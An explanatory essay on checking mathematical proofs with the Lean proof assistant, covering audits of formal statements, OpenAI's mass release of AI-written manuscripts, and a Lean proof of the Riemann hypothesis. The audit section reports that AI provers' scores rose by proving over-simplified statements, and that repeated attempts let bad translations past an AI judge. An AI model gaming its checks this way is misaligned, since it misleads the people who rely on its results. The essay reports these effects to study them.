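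A reader who sees only the last line of the file, "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes", can't tell which definition it uses. Testing the definition on 4 would expose the mistake immediately.

Buzzard's own example goes wrong in the opposite direction. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. His short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3, both sides are 0.

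Formalisation is much better at exposing statements that are too strong than statements that are too weak. Lean will never accept a proof of the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so trying to prove it would reveal the mistake. Lean would accept a proof of the trivial version of Goldbach's conjecture, so that mistake could go unnoticed.

This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of one kind of algebraic structure. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. Understanding the statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He writes in the Xena post that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If one of the listed groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably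 be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof wouldn't reveal that the definition of "simple" was too narrow, because the theorem would then cover fewer groups and be easier to prove.

Reading 5,600 lines at the speed recommended for code inspections would take 28 to 56 hours. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacks the necessary definitions. Once experts have added and checked those definitions, everyone can reuse them.

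### Audits of formal statements

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, re-examined 488 competition problems used to test AI provers. Each problem is stated in ordinary language and in Lean. They found that the two versions didn't match in more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 of the Lean statements.

These flaws left only 16 problems (3%) unprovable, for instance through a missing bracket. Many others were too easy because the Lean version omitted part of the problem, gave away the answer, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

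Such simplifications can inflate an AI system's results. In one test, an AI translator wrote the Lean statements and an AI prover tried to prove them. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems. When Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for proofs of problems that had been simplified too much, the score fell to 49.2%. More than a third of the accepted proofs were for a much easier problem than the one in the competition.

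They also compared an AI judge's verdicts on the translations with those of people who knew Lean. These are the shares of problems with an approved translation, for half of the original problem set.

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Approved by the AI judge | Approved by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
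| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The AI judge was stricter than the people when each problem got a single attempt, but with up to 128 attempts it approved a translation of almost every problem, including many that people then rejected. Repeating the attempt until the judge approves makes it more likely that a bad translation will get through because of some weakness in the judge, which is consistent with the argument about selection against the reviewer. The models are old by 2026 standards, but the same thing could happen with newer ones.

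Unclear problems explain only a minority of the errors in another collection, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, which states open problems in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have fixed 291 Lean statements that didn't capture the intended problem. In at least 83% of these cases, the ordinary-language statement was accurate and explicit, but the translator made a mistake. AI systems help find such errors by regularly trying to solve the problems, since an unexpectedly easy proof suggests that the Lean statement is faulty.

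These numbers don't give a general rate of faulty statements. The miniF2F problems were known to contain mistakes before the audit, and the 291 fixes don't include errors that nobody has noticed.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an internal AI model. The next day, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs (Aaronson, 2026). His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems but found the AI's paper on it bewildering.

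OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean version.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 more proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal in research mathematics. If each withdrawal or repair affected a different manuscript, the total is 17 of the 722, or about 2%. But that counts only the problems readers found in the first four days, when hardly anyone had understood the papers.

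In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more Lean versions over time. It had also warned that the results without Lean versions "could have issues", as quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

A Lean file doesn't always cover the paper's main result. According to Buzzard's Xena post, about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code came with code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw a "Lean" label beside the paper's title could easily have assumed it did. People may make the same mistake about "verified" software. In mid-November, nobody had yet answered all four of Buzzard's questions for many of the files, though he had no reason to expect failures.

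### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that every zero of the function, apart from certain well-understood ones, has real part ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

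Nobody could referee the proof by reading it, because at 200 lines an hour one person would need more than 40 years of full-time work. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later by answering Buzzard's four questions.

The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well over a year earlier, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. It was written without any particular proof in mind, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's. Two independent programs then confirmed that his library proves exactly this statement.

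Andrew Sutherland of MIT was among the first of dozens of people to compile the library's 175,187 files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reported that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out assuming the result as an extra axiom. An independent checker written in another programming language accepted the full proof in under half an hour, as did several others, including Breitner's verified checker. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

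This is much stronger evidence than the Kepler referees could offer, and it took a day instead of four years. But it depended on unusually good conditions. The theorem was famous, its statement was short and already vetted, and many skilled volunteers set aside other work to help. The 372 problems in OpenAI's release couldn't all get that attention.

### Proofs that people have also understood

A Lean certificate does not give mathematicians an explanation, which many of them want more than certainty. According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and he put the Riemann proof last.

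The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with far fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. A startup, Physical Superintelligence, announced an AI-generated proof in November 2026. In 2019 Aaronson had written about an earlier human attempt that turned out to be wrong. He believed the AI-generated proof before he had understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it (Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

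*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), an exposition by four of those experts, reorganises the argument into four main steps and accepts weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. The four used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the proof, which another Anthropic model had found. Without the certificate, one might worry that the public models would miss the same errors as the model that found the proof.

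OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas for a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song carefully verified the argument and then simplified it, as they explain in a passage quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Simplifying a proof is also a form of review, since it is hard to rewrite a step without working out why it holds. It also leaves the next reader with fewer steps to check.

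Checking a formal proof doesn't verify the written proof unless the two match. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The accompanying Lean proof doesn't match the written argument. The theorem can therefore be right, because Lean accepted one proof of it, while the written proof that people read contains mistakes that Lean never checked.

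AI models can also help check proofs that have no Lean version. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that tried to prove a general form of the same hypothesis. One expert, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within hours, other readers told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. Torres doesn't report how serious the problems were, or whether Conrad had already found any.

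### The load on referees

Each of OpenAI's results took ChatGPT Pro an average of about three hours of computing. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take roughly 58,000 hours, or about 32 person-years of full-time work. Papers as hard to read as the one Moshkovitz described could take much longer.

Much of this work has so far bypassed journals. OpenAI published its manuscripts in an online code repository, with its own procedure for corrections, and said it would pay for workshops where mathematicians could study the main results. Blanc and colleagues don't intend to submit their exposition to a journal. These releases provide little evidence of how ordinary referees are coping, but they show volunteers and outside experts doing work that an editor would once have organised.

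Lean could relieve referees of much of the checking. Aaronson says that the certificates now attached to major AI proofs go considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand. A referee who trusts the certificate can concentrate on whether the formal statement is right and whether the result matters. Authors can also use Lean to check their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

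Seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, want to formalise mathematics on a large scale but fear the effects of rushing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they warn that a badly run effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could undermine every later theorem that uses it, and a referee would have little reason to check it again.

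### How often published proofs are wrong

We can't estimate an error rate for published proofs from these cases. People remember Kempe's proof because it was wrong for so long, and the proof of the Kepler conjecture because it was so hard to referee. Scholze chose his theorem for formalisation because he doubted it. Thousands of ordinary papers have neither become famous for an error nor been checked by machine.

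Counting published corrections would underestimate the number of faulty proofs, because errors in papers that nobody reads closely go uncorrected. Counting reverts underestimates the amount of faulty code in much the same way.

A better estimate would come from formalising a random sample of published papers and recording how many proofs needed more than a routine repair. That would have taken too much work when formalising the Kepler proof took 20 work-years, but AI translation may now make it practical. Researchers would need to choose the sample before they knew which proofs were easy to formalise. They would also need experts to decide whether each failure came from the original proof or from the translation, and to check that the successful translations hadn't made the theorem easier to prove.
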